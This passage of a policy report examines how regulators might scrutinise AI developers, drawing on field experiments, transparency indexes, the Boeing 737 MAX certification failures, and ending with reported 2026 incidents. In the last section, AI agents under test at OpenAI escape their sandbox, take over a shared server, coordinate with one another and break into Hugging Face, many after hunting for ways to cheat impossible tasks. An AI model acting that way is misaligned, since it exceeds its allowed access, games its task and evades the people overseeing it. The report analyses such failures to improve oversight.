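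Moving the checks around can help. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, tested this with roadside checkpoints for drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. They randomly assigned police stations either to keep the checkpoint at the best location or to rotate it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, and the researchers' estimates suggest that drivers learned where the police were and adapted.

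The comparison is a warning to any regulator that ranks practices by danger and always reviews the most dangerous one, because the police had put the fixed checkpoint where it should have done the most good. But the result applies better to some practices than to others. A drunk driver can take another road the same night, but a developer that rebuilds its storage system to pass a review of weight security can't easily go back to the old one, so a fixed review may do lasting good. Fixed reviews are weaker for daily habits, such as checking a test environment before each run, because staff can drop these habits as soon as the examiner turns to something else.

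Checks also have to rotate faster than those being checked can learn the pattern. Police can move a checkpoint overnight, while a deep review of one practice may take months. An examiner could combine deep review with quick rotation by keeping a long review of weight security and, every few weeks, asking for the last ten days of records on some other practice.

### Improvement at firms nobody visited

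Scrutiny can also benefit places that were not examined. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers with large penalties, generally only when the penalty exceeded a set amount. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that threshold to compare cases that were similar except for the publicity.

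After a press release, other workplaces broke fewer safety rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The fall in injuries means that employers did more than tidy their records before an inspector came.

News about audits spread in Chile as well, but officials there may have learned from it to avoid auctions. This is probably because an official who heard about the checklist could switch to a direct contract and still get the goods, while a factory manager who read about a competitor's fine for an unguarded machine had no equally easy alternative to fitting a guard.

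This suggests that an AI regulator should publicise failures that have a clear remedy. If other developers read that a company left old accounts with access to its model weights, they would know what to look for in their own systems, whereas reading that its description of its internal controls was inconsistent would lead them to edit their own descriptions. The regulator would need to wait until the company had closed the accounts, since an earlier announcement would help thieves as well as competitors.

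There are about six frontier developers, so one announcement could prompt at most five others to improve, whereas OSHA's press releases could reach a great many employers. Each announcement would therefore save far fewer inspections. But a frontier developer is much more likely than a small factory to hear about a competitor's failure and to have specialists who can check for the same flaw within days. Publicity probably works well on each developer, even if it can't replace 210 inspections.

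### What would happen inside an AI developer

Displacement was clearest in Chile and Ecuador, where people could easily switch to an alternative that examiners could barely check. AI developers have several such alternatives, including using a model internally instead of releasing it and making vague promises instead of precise ones. Chilean officials apparently learned what auditors checked only by going through an audit or hearing about one, but a developer's lawyers can read the law and the auditor's published methods before the first review begins. Developers will therefore probably respond sooner than Chilean officials did, perhaps in the first year.

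Developers are also richer than nursing homes. A home with a fixed number of nurses can improve one kind of care only by taking time from another, unless the two overlap. A developer could hire more engineers for the review without reassigning anyone, but it might not. People who understand both security and frontier models are scarce, and the fastest way to prepare is to reassign someone who already knows the system. The risk of displacing other work is therefore greatest in the weeks before a review, and lower if the developer has had a year to recruit.

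Shared tools matter more than they did in any of these studies, because a developer's practices often depend on the same accounts, networks and logs. If Lu is right about nursing care, a deep review of one practice should help those that use the same tools and may harm those that only draw on the same budget. For a deep review of model-weight security, that would mean roughly the following:

| Practice not under review | What it shares with weight security | Likely effect |
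|---|---|---|
| Containment of test environments | Network logs and some of the same engineers | Better monitoring, but less time for checks that only containment needs |
| Limits on internal deployment | Accounts and access controls | Improvement |
| Incident response | Logs and on-call staff | Improvement, except during preparation for the review |
| Alignment testing | Mostly budget and managers' attention | Neglect, if the budget is fixed |
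| Dangerous-capability tests | Mostly budget and managers' attention | Neglect, if the budget is fixed |

These are guesses based on how the work overlaps, and a particular company could easily differ. For example, if one team runs both the test environments and the alignment tests, the loss could fall on containment instead.

The guesses suggest which practices to review together. If all three were equally dangerous and equally easy to examine, an examiner with time for two deep reviews would get more from weight security and alignment testing than from weight security and internal deployment, because the weight security review would probably help internal deployment somewhat anyway. An examiner who suspected that staff could use a dangerous research model without restriction should still review internal deployment directly, because overlapping tools give only partial protection.

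A regulator would also need a way to notice displacement. The Chilean researchers had a record of every purchase, including those that auditors hardly checked. Zou had satellites, and Lu had inspectors who still visited nursing homes and checked what the published scores left out. Ecuador's tax authority could see that reported costs had risen but couldn't tell how many were real without an expensive audit. Before announcing a deep review, a regulator could collect a few simple figures on each of the eight practices, such as how many people work on it, how often the company runs its main tests and how many known faults are still open. If the number of alignment tests then halved while the company prepared for a security review, the regulator would know within months, provided it had chosen figures the company couldn't easily inflate.

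## Whether AI developers improved what outsiders scored or tested

No regulator has published such figures from before and after a deep review of an AI developer. The nearest substitutes are two public scorecards, a study of developers' promises to the White House, and the British government's tests of safeguards. Developers often published what the scorers asked for, and some safeguards improved a great deal while testers kept attacking them. Showing that scrutiny caused these changes is harder, because nobody measured similar practices that outsiders had not scored or tested.

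### Three editions of a transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities give companies that build large AI models one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, such as how much computing power they used for training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

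The rise in 2024 is fairly good evidence that companies respond to questions. The 100 items were the same as in 2023, but this time the researchers asked each company to report on every item instead of searching for the information themselves. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 items.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers added 55 items, adapted 36 from old ones and kept only nine unchanged. Many of the changes made points harder to earn. Companies used to get a point for any clear description of what their model could do, but now they must list the abilities they deliberately trained it to have. Several companies were also new to the index, and only seven of the 13 prepared their own reports. Those seven scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal things the researchers could not find.

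Six companies have appeared in every edition: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average score rose by about 7 points between 2023 and 2025, although all six lost points in the last year. AI21 Labs gained 41 points over the two years and Meta lost 23. (Wan and colleagues print two 2025 scores for Anthropic and for Meta, three points apart. With the lower ones, the average gain is about 6 points.)

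The same six companies can also be compared by area, using the scores in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and the 2025 edition:

| Area | Average share of points, 2023 | Average share of points, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on acceptable use | 47% | 73% |
| Measures to reduce risks | 37% | 53% |
| Risks | 33% | 43% |
| Access to the model | 50% | 42% |
| Computing used in training | 14% | 11% |
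| Capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The researchers scored all six areas in both years, so being scored can't explain why some rose and others fell. Stricter wording probably accounts for much of the drop in the capabilities score. The items on computing changed much less, and companies seem to have withheld commercially valuable information in that area. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but didn't name a supplier in 2025. Google told the researchers that exact figures could help competitors work out its methods.

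Customers may also have influenced developers more than the index did. The three highest scorers in 2025 were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask about them. European law came too late to explain much of the change, since the code of practice appeared midway through the scoring.

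After companies saw their provisional scores in August 2025, they quickly clarified, corrected or updated an average of 19 items, and their final scores were about 10 points higher. Some of these changes only fixed the researchers' mistakes, but the speed suggests that a company can often improve a disclosure score without changing its practices.

### A promise about model weights

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wan et al., 2025), the companies promised to make sure their products were safe before release, protect their systems and earn the public's trust. Their records were weakest on securing model weights. Wan and colleagues report that 11 of the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024 had published nothing to show they were keeping that promise.

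In 2025 the transparency index added an item on how companies prevent theft of their model weights. Eight of the 13 companies it covered earned the point, and Wan and colleagues say that some of them disclosed their measures because of the index. This is the clearest sign in the index that asking about a specific practice led companies to disclose it. The change from five of 16 companies to eight of 13 isn't a measured improvement, because the two groups overlap only partly.

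The same edition also added an item on how much a model's training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its abilities, and no company earned that point. Disclosing such overlap would make a model's results look worse, whereas describing security measures in general terms carries little risk for a company. An examiner who asks for documents should therefore expect the quickest answers on subjects where disclosure is unlikely to hurt the company.

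### Whistleblowing policies and safety grades

In the winter edition of its AI Safety Index, which covers evidence up to 8 November 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy soon. Anthropic had published it by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence for the next edition. The institute dates the policy's latest version to February 2026 in one place and to 24 March in another. OpenAI already had a public policy and updated it in January.

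Google DeepMind described its policy to the institute but hasn't published it. Fortune (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, argued that companies had begun to take the index more seriously and cited Google's greater openness as an example of progress. He is not a neutral judge of his own organisation's influence.

The dates are consistent with the index having influenced companies, but they also fit California's SB 53, whose requirement for an anonymous reporting channel took effect on 1 January 2026. That requirement may explain why companies worked on their policies that winter, though the rules the institute cites don't require companies to publish them. The EU code lists publishing the policy as one example of a healthy attitude to risk, so it could also have encouraged Anthropic to publish.

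Meta seems to have followed the law more closely than the index. It told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a way for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses almost the same words.

The Chinese companies offer a rough comparison with Anthropic. In the winter edition, the institute marked down Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud and told them to publish whistleblowing policies, but none had done so by the following June. According to the institute, China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially in AI safety. The three companies differ from Anthropic in many other ways.

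The institute's survey also has 16 questions on whistleblowing but only three on internal deployment. Whistleblowing policies improved visibly, whereas only OpenAI explained how its outside tests related to internal use. It said that testing had finished after a period of broad use by staff. Google DeepMind, however, added internal deployment to its safety framework.

This pattern would appear if developers improved what outsiders were examining, but also if they made the changes that were quickest to make. A company can publish an existing policy in a day, while withholding a new model from its own researchers until outsiders have tested it could delay its work by weeks.

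Even within whistleblowing, companies did better on promises than on procedures. The institute scores 29 features of each policy from 0 to 10. Anthropic got full marks for provisions specific to AI safety, such as protecting employees who report a breach of its framework. It averaged 3 for how it investigates reports and 0 for the group of features that includes staff training and independent checks of the whistleblowing system. OpenAI and Google also got 0 for that group. The institute gives a zero when it has no information, so some of these procedures may exist.

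A good policy also doesn't guarantee that a company treats people well. Meta averaged 4.7 across the 29 features, not far behind the leaders, but the reviewers criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical book.

The grades for whole areas show a similar gap between documents and conduct. Of the eight companies in both editions, three got a higher grade for their safety frameworks and two got a lower one. In risk assessment, which covers tests that companies have run, one grade rose and six fell. In the winter edition, the institute criticised Anthropic for not running a trial of how much its latest model helped people do dangerous tasks. By June, no company had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute assessed.

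Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, even though these promises were in the frameworks that reviewers read most closely. Competition apparently influenced the companies more than the prospect of a better grade.

Small changes in the grades mean little, because the panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven, each reviewer decided how much weight to give each item, and reviewers may expect more of companies as models become more dangerous. But a change of reviewers is unlikely to explain why six of eight grades for risk assessment fell while the grades for frameworks stayed about level. New legal deadlines are a more likely reason, since California and Europe both require companies to write frameworks.

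The index can't show whether companies neglected anything to earn these grades. The institute doesn't grade the protection of model weights, because companies disclose too little about it. If a company improved its whistleblowing policy while its engineers had less time for weight security, its grades would reflect only the improvement.

### Safeguards against biological misuse

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has evaluated advanced models since November 2023, tests safeguards by trying to break them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 40 times as long to get around the newer model's safeguards against biological misuse. An attack that took 15 minutes to find on the older model would have taken ten hours on the newer one.

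This is better evidence of real improvement than either index provides, but it concerns one pair of models. The institute also found universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, including the newer model.

techUK, a trade association, reports in its summary that safeguards improved most against biological misuse and unevenly elsewhere. Developers may have worked hardest where they expected the institute to keep testing. But the institute has good reason to concentrate on the most dangerous requests, and developers have the same reason to block them. The two would then improve and test the same safeguards even if neither paid any attention to the other.

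A good part of the progress probably came from models becoming more capable. Wan and colleagues note that several companies decided they needed new protections against biological risks before releasing their models. A model that can't help anyone make a biological weapon doesn't need a strong filter, so developers would have built these filters at about this time anyway.

Biological requests may also be easier to block than cybersecurity requests. Few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a developer can refuse a wide range of questions without losing much business. But a security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about a software flaw, which makes it much harder to refuse only the criminal.

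The UK's AISI says differences between systems usually depend on how much effort and money the company has put into its defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Companies could therefore probably do better in neglected areas if they chose to. But progress has been slower for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards themselves, which testing cannot prevent.

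The institute also helps companies fix what it finds, so the companies it tests get free expert advice as well as pressure to improve. If they improved mainly because of the advice, a regulator that only graded companies would get much less improvement from the same number of tests.

### An experiment with 48 pairs

A regulator could separate the effect of scrutiny from these other causes by choosing at random what to review. Six developers and eight practices make 48 pairs, such as containment at one particular developer. The experiment would have four steps:

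1. Examiners measure all 48 pairs on a scale from 0 to 100, using short practical tests. For containment, they might try to open a connection from inside a test environment.
2. They draw two practices at each developer for deep review, making 12 in all. To keep the draw balanced, they choose each practice at one or two developers.
3. They tell the developers the result and carry out the deep reviews over the following months.
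4. A year after the first measurements, other examiners who don't know the result of the draw measure all 48 pairs again.

The estimated effect of a deep review is the average change in the 12 reviewed pairs minus the average change in the other 36. If reviewed practices improve by 12 points and the others by 4, the estimate is 8 points. New laws, more demanding customers and more capable models would affect both groups about equally. Practical tests would keep a developer from raising its score just by publishing a better description of the practice.

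Suppose the change varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the estimate is then

*10 × √(1/12 + 1/36) = 3.3 points*

That gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so an effect of 8 would just stand out from chance.

The experiment is affordable. If each of the 96 measurements takes one week of an auditor's time and each of the 12 deep reviews takes 18 weeks, the total is 312 weeks. That would occupy about seven full-time auditors for a year and cost $6.2 million at the $20,000 a week assumed for the earlier audit budget.

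The measurements must not turn into reviews themselves. If developers prepared for a one-week test as carefully as for an 18-week review, all 48 pairs would get the same attention and the experiment would show no effect. Examiners could avoid this by keeping the dates secret and using records that already exist, such as last month's access logs. They would also have to act at once on any serious flaws they found in the first round. If they removed the pairs with such flaws before the draw, the comparison among the rest would still be fair.

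### Why shared staff spoil the comparison

The calculation assumes that a deep review of one practice doesn't affect the developer's other practices. This is false if the review draws engineers away from those practices, much as the Chilean audits drew spending away from auctions.

Suppose each of a developer's two reviewed practices improves by 9 points. The result then depends on what happens to the other six:

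| What the reviews do to the other six practices | Change in each of the six | Effect the experiment reports | Total change across all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take staff away from them | −3 | 12 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 9 | +18 |
| Improve tools they share | +3 | 6 | +36 |

The effect measured in the experiment is largest when the reviews do the least good. In the top row, the other six practices lose exactly as much as the two reviewed ones gain, and those losses make the reviewed practices look better by comparison. A regulator that trusted this figure might order more deep reviews of a kind that only shifted work from one practice to another.

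If scores for the six unreviewed practices fell by 3 points over the year, shared staff might be the cause, but so might a budget cut or a new model that was harder to test. The regulator needs to know how the same practices would have scored if fewer of the developer's other practices had been reviewed.

A regulator with 12 deep reviews to divide among six developers could vary the number each developer gets to find out whether reviews help or hurt the practices left unreviewed. Three developers chosen at random would get one review each, and the other three would get three each. If reviews draw staff away from other work, the unreviewed practices should do worse at the developers with three reviews. If shared tools matter more, those practices should do better.

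This fixes the bias but leaves very little data. There are 36 unreviewed practices, but a reorganisation or a rushed release can affect every practice at a developer at once, so for this question the regulator has closer to six observations than 36. Suppose the average change in unreviewed practices varies between developers with a standard deviation of 5 points. The margin of error is then about 11 points, too wide to detect a loss of 3 points on every unreviewed practice.

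Counting the possible draws leads to the same conclusion. There are only 20 ways to choose three developers out of six, so even if all three developers with more reviews did worse than all three with fewer, that result would occur by chance one time in 20.

The regulator could repeat the experiment the next year and swap the two groups, so that each developer served as its own comparison. With the same assumptions, the margin would fall to about 8 points. But effects from the first year could carry over. A developer that had rebuilt its storage system for a review would keep the new system after the swap, which would obscure the difference between the two years. Reducing the margin to 3 points in a single year would take more than 40 developers.

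Records of how safety engineers spend their time would help more than another year of scores. Even records from a single developer could show the same engineers moving from one practice to another before a review, early enough for the regulator to ask the developer to move them back.

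## The Boeing 737 MAX and the hazard left to light review

Records of engineers' time could show a regulator that a practice is losing staff, but not that it has become more dangerous since the regulator decided to review it lightly. American aviation regulators missed such a change in the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

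The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had let Boeing staff handle safety documents on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

### What the FAA keeps and what it delegates

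A manufacturer must show that a new airliner meets each rule that applies to it. The FAA can check the evidence itself or delegate the job to an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a unit of the manufacturer's employees who approve work on the FAA's behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form because it gives them access to more experts. Airliners have become very safe under this system, with about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide in the five years before the review.

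On the MAX, the FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, and later handed over others it had meant to keep. The Joint Authorities Technical Review couldn't establish how items were selected to go to the FAA's engineers. Staff numbers probably limited the choice. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. That left two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

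The hazard rating is one of two other factors that affect how closely the FAA looks at an item. The manufacturer rates each possible failure on a scale from minor to catastrophic, and must provide more proof when the rating is worse. A minor failure needs no numerical estimate of how often it will happen.

Scrutiny also depends on whether the item is new. The MAX was the 13th model of an aircraft first certified in 1967, so Boeing mainly had to show compliance for the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. This saves work, as does the EU's rule for AI models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. But the sensor that triggered MCAS in both crashes had the same design as on the previous 737, and none of the changes affected it. MCAS depended on that sensor, but the process focused on the effects of a change rather than on the old parts that could affect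 it.

### MCAS from the first slides to the crashes

Boeing was competing with a more fuel-efficient Airbus and chose to put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines had to sit higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. In certain steep, high-speed turns, pilots would feel the control column slacken, although the rules required smooth resistance. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

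Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor. It rated an unwanted activation as hazardous, which meant showing that the probability was no more than one in ten million. The safety assessment reached that figure partly by assuming that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range only one-thousandth of the time:

*1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000*

The system itself could therefore fail with a probability of one in 10,000 and still meet the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for this calculation.

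Boeing relied on pilots to deal with an unwanted MCAS activation. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

Boeing had reason from the start to doubt that pilots would respond quickly enough. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The pilot found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing never told the FAA about it.

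The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review and later delegated them to Boeing's unit. Meanwhile, the function changed:

| Date | What happened | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Boeing introduced MCAS as a minor modification that worked only at higher speeds | Two lines in a presentation of 482 slides |
| June 2013 | A Boeing employee wrote that emphasising MCAS as new might mean more certification and training work | Boeing presented MCAS as an extension of an existing system |
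| March 2016 | Boeing's programme leaders approved a more powerful MCAS that also worked at low speeds | Flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers did not |
| March 2016 | Hours after that approval, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA agreed, after Boeing said MCAS operated far outside normal flight |
| March 2017 | The FAA certified the aircraft | It still lacked a full understanding of the MCAS safety assessments |
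| October 2018 | A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia | The FAA told pilots how to respond to unwanted stabilizer movement |
| January 2019 | The FAA carried out its first detailed review of MCAS | The FAA never finalised the resulting report |
| March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed | The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later |

Insurance Journal (2020) reports on the 2012 slides and states that the 2016 change let the new version move the stabilizer more than four times as far. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general as finding that Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents detailing the change. The FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed didn't know about the change.

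Boeing also did not update its safety assessment, which covered Revision C of the software requirements. In that revision, MCAS worked only at high speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in Revision D, during flight tests, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment.

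A separate analysis of sensor failures had a similar gap. Boeing studied only the worst combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It already considered that combination catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so a false reading from that sensor alone was enough to activate it.

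Boeing also reasoned that several unwanted activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would correct the stabilizer after each. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times while the same sensor set off other alarms. The day before, another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft because a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabilizer. They didn't record what they had done, so the next crew never learned of it.

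### The early rating that nobody reopened

Light review may have been reasonable for the MCAS that Boeing first described. Even after the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review had no concerns about how the high-speed function worked when nothing failed. The 2016 version was more powerful and worked in more of the flight range, but its level of review was still based on the old description. Boeing hadn't updated the certification plans, and the FAA had no reliable way to notice when an item it had delegated needed closer review.

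Concealment is a different problem. Boeing told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that it had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA and described it as new. That can be true even if the FAA didn't know how MCAS had changed. But in a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

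More honesty from Boeing might not have been enough, because the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS and this still didn't lead anyone to take back the delegated work. A regulator needs a developer that reports changes and a named official who must then reconsider the level of review.

Commercial pressure made both failures more likely. Boeing had a reason to play down MCAS because it wanted to avoid extra certification and training. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on members of the Boeing unit that did the delegated review. They generally had to try to settle their questions inside the company before taking them to the FAA. A rule for reopening reviews would not protect employees from this pressure if they were afraid to use it.

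It is less certain that a deep review would have prevented the crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. But the four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, and the team found no studies to support it. An FAA engineer who checked Boeing's work against that guidance might have approved the assumption. The FAA and Boeing had broadly followed the established certification process, so a compliance review alone could have missed the danger. Testing airline pilots who weren't expecting a fault would have been much more likely to expose the mistake.

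### Europe's rule for choosing the depth of review

The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that other authorities publish criteria for choosing what to examine. These typically include how critical or novel an item is and what past experience suggests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has such a rule, called "level of involvement", which the EU put into law in 2019.

Under the rule, the manufacturer divides its certification work into groups of related tasks and proposes how involved EASA should be in each. EASA then asks how likely it is that the manufacturer has missed a breach of the rules, and how much harm the breach could do. It considers four things:

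- Novelty: whether the design, or the way the manufacturer shows that it complies, is new or unusual.
- Complexity: how hard the design is to understand and test.
- Severity: how dangerous a failure would be.
- The manufacturer's record: how well it has done this kind of work before.

Depending on the result, EASA may accept the manufacturer's work without checking it, or may read much of the data and attend tests. These questions cover two of the three terms in the earlier formula for deciding where to spend an hour of review, the likelihood of a flaw and the harm it would cause. They omit the third, the chance that an examiner would find and fix the flaw.

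EASA must revise its level of involvement when new information warrants it, and the manufacturer must report events that could appreciably change the risk. Under such a rule, the 2016 redesign should have led to a new decision about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought MCAS should have counted as novel anyway, because it differed so much from the version on an earlier Boeing military tanker. Boeing's engineers had cited that tanker as a reason not to call MCAS new.

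There is no proof that the rule would have worked. EASA had itself reviewed the MAX before the crashes, under earlier procedures, and accepted the aircraft. The rule also depends on the manufacturer to report changes, so a company that hides a change can keep its light review.

### An illustration with two AI practices

The example below applies EASA's four factors to an imaginary AI developer. No AI regulator has adopted this rule, and the ratings are invented.

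The developer gives every new model the same test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. It also plans to let copies of a research model manage its training computers overnight without a person approving each step, which it has never done before.

| | Repeated capability test | New autonomous internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Low: same questions and methods as for the last six models | High: no model has had these permissions before |
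| Complexity | Low: one model answers a fixed set of questions | High: many copies share accounts, tools and networks |
| Severity | High: a missed ability could reach the public | High: the copies could disable safeguards or leak model weights |
| Developer's record | Good: outsiders have repeated the test and got the same results | None for this kind of work |
| Suggested review | Light: read the results and rerun a random tenth of the questions | Deep: inspect the permissions and try to make the copies exceed them before the deployment starts |

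An examiner who ranked practices only by severity would treat these two alike. The other factors favour spending most of the time on the deployment. A good record in testing shouldn't earn the developer a lighter review of the deployment, because running a fixed test well is weak evidence that its staff can control a large group of models.

Light review of the test is safe only while new models resemble the old ones. If the developer gives a model new laboratory tools, for example, written questions may miss what the model can do with those tools. The examiner should then reconsider the rating even though the test, like the MAX's sensor, hasn't changed.

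Now suppose the deployment starts with only 100 copies, which can read records of training runs but can't alter anything. The examiner gives it a light review. A few months later, 400 copies can rewrite the training code. The developer's original description was accurate, but the light review no longer fits what the developer is doing.

The examiner could agree in advance on which changes would reopen the decision, such as any permission to alter code or more than a doubling of the number of copies. The increase should be measured from the last deep review, or from the original decision if there has been none. Otherwise small increases could add up without reopening the decision, as successive model updates could under the EU code.

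An examiner can reopen a decision without doing a full review. If the developer reports 40 changes a year and the examiner spends two hours on each, that takes 80 hours, or about two weeks of work. Most changes could keep their light review. The developer might still plan its changes to stay just below the thresholds, so the examiner should also pick a few unreported changes at random from the developer's records and check whether the developer should have reported them.

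### What American law changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but limited it in several ways:

- For a critical feature of an airliner, the FAA must check the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates the safety findings, unless the task is routine.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move flight controls without a pilot's command, and about later changes that would materially alter what they have told it.
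- The FAA must set points during certification at which it considers whether changes have made a system novel or unusual.
- The FAA must approve the individual members of a manufacturer's unit, and the manufacturer's supervisors may not interfere with their work.

The duty to reconsider a system at set points most directly addresses the outdated rating of MCAS. The disclosure rules target concealment, and the ban on interference targets commercial pressure. The check on human behaviour would have covered the four-second assumption, but it works only if the FAA tests such assumptions instead of comparing them with its own guidance.

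The FAA had already taken back some delegated work before the law passed. HSToday reports that when the FAA recertified the MAX in November 2020, it made the compliance findings on the design changes itself. It also required Boeing to show how the changes affected the wider system that included MCAS. The FAA (2022) says the safety issues addressed include MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabilizer.

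Keeping the review inside the FAA didn't remove the pressure, however. A Senate Commerce Committee staff report found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

Two months after the law passed, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, reported that the agency still had no risk-based method for overseeing manufacturers' units and that the structure of Boeing's unit didn't ensure its members were independent enough. The report came too early to judge the law, but it concluded that "much work remains" (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

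An expert panel created by the law reported on Boeing in February 2024. It found that a reorganisation had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with the unit's members, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. This is evidence of partial progress in reducing managers' pressure on the unit, but it doesn't show whether the FAA now notices when a delegated item becomes more dangerous. Accident figures can't answer that question quickly either, because fatal crashes are rare.

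The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and two were still listed as open in June 2026. One is to establish formal procedures for the FAA group that evaluates how pilots will operate a new aircraft. The other is to update the FAA's rule for changed aircraft to address new technology in old designs.

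## The 2026 incidents in AI developers' test environments

A test environment can become more dangerous even if nobody changes it, because the models inside it become more capable. Developers measure how well a model can break into computers by giving it practice targets in a sandbox, usually with its normal safeguards switched off. A weak model can do little harm if the sandbox has a gap. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic concedes that a test with only fictional targets can look low-risk, and that developers need to think differently about such threats as models improve.

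### Warnings at OpenAI before the attack

In July, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out tasks with software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but they shared an internal server that supplied them with software. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
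|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed at about that time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared server during a cybersecurity test | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and restricted access to it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Had resumed cybersecurity tests the day before |
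| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | Staff followed up an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

The agents had therefore got online more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand that the agents were cooperating. OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning mostly when employees used them for coding, not during research runs like these.

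Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined the attack at OpenAI's request. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because their assigned task was impossible, so the test's poor design made its badly sealed environment more dangerous. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

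### An open connection at Anthropic's testing partner

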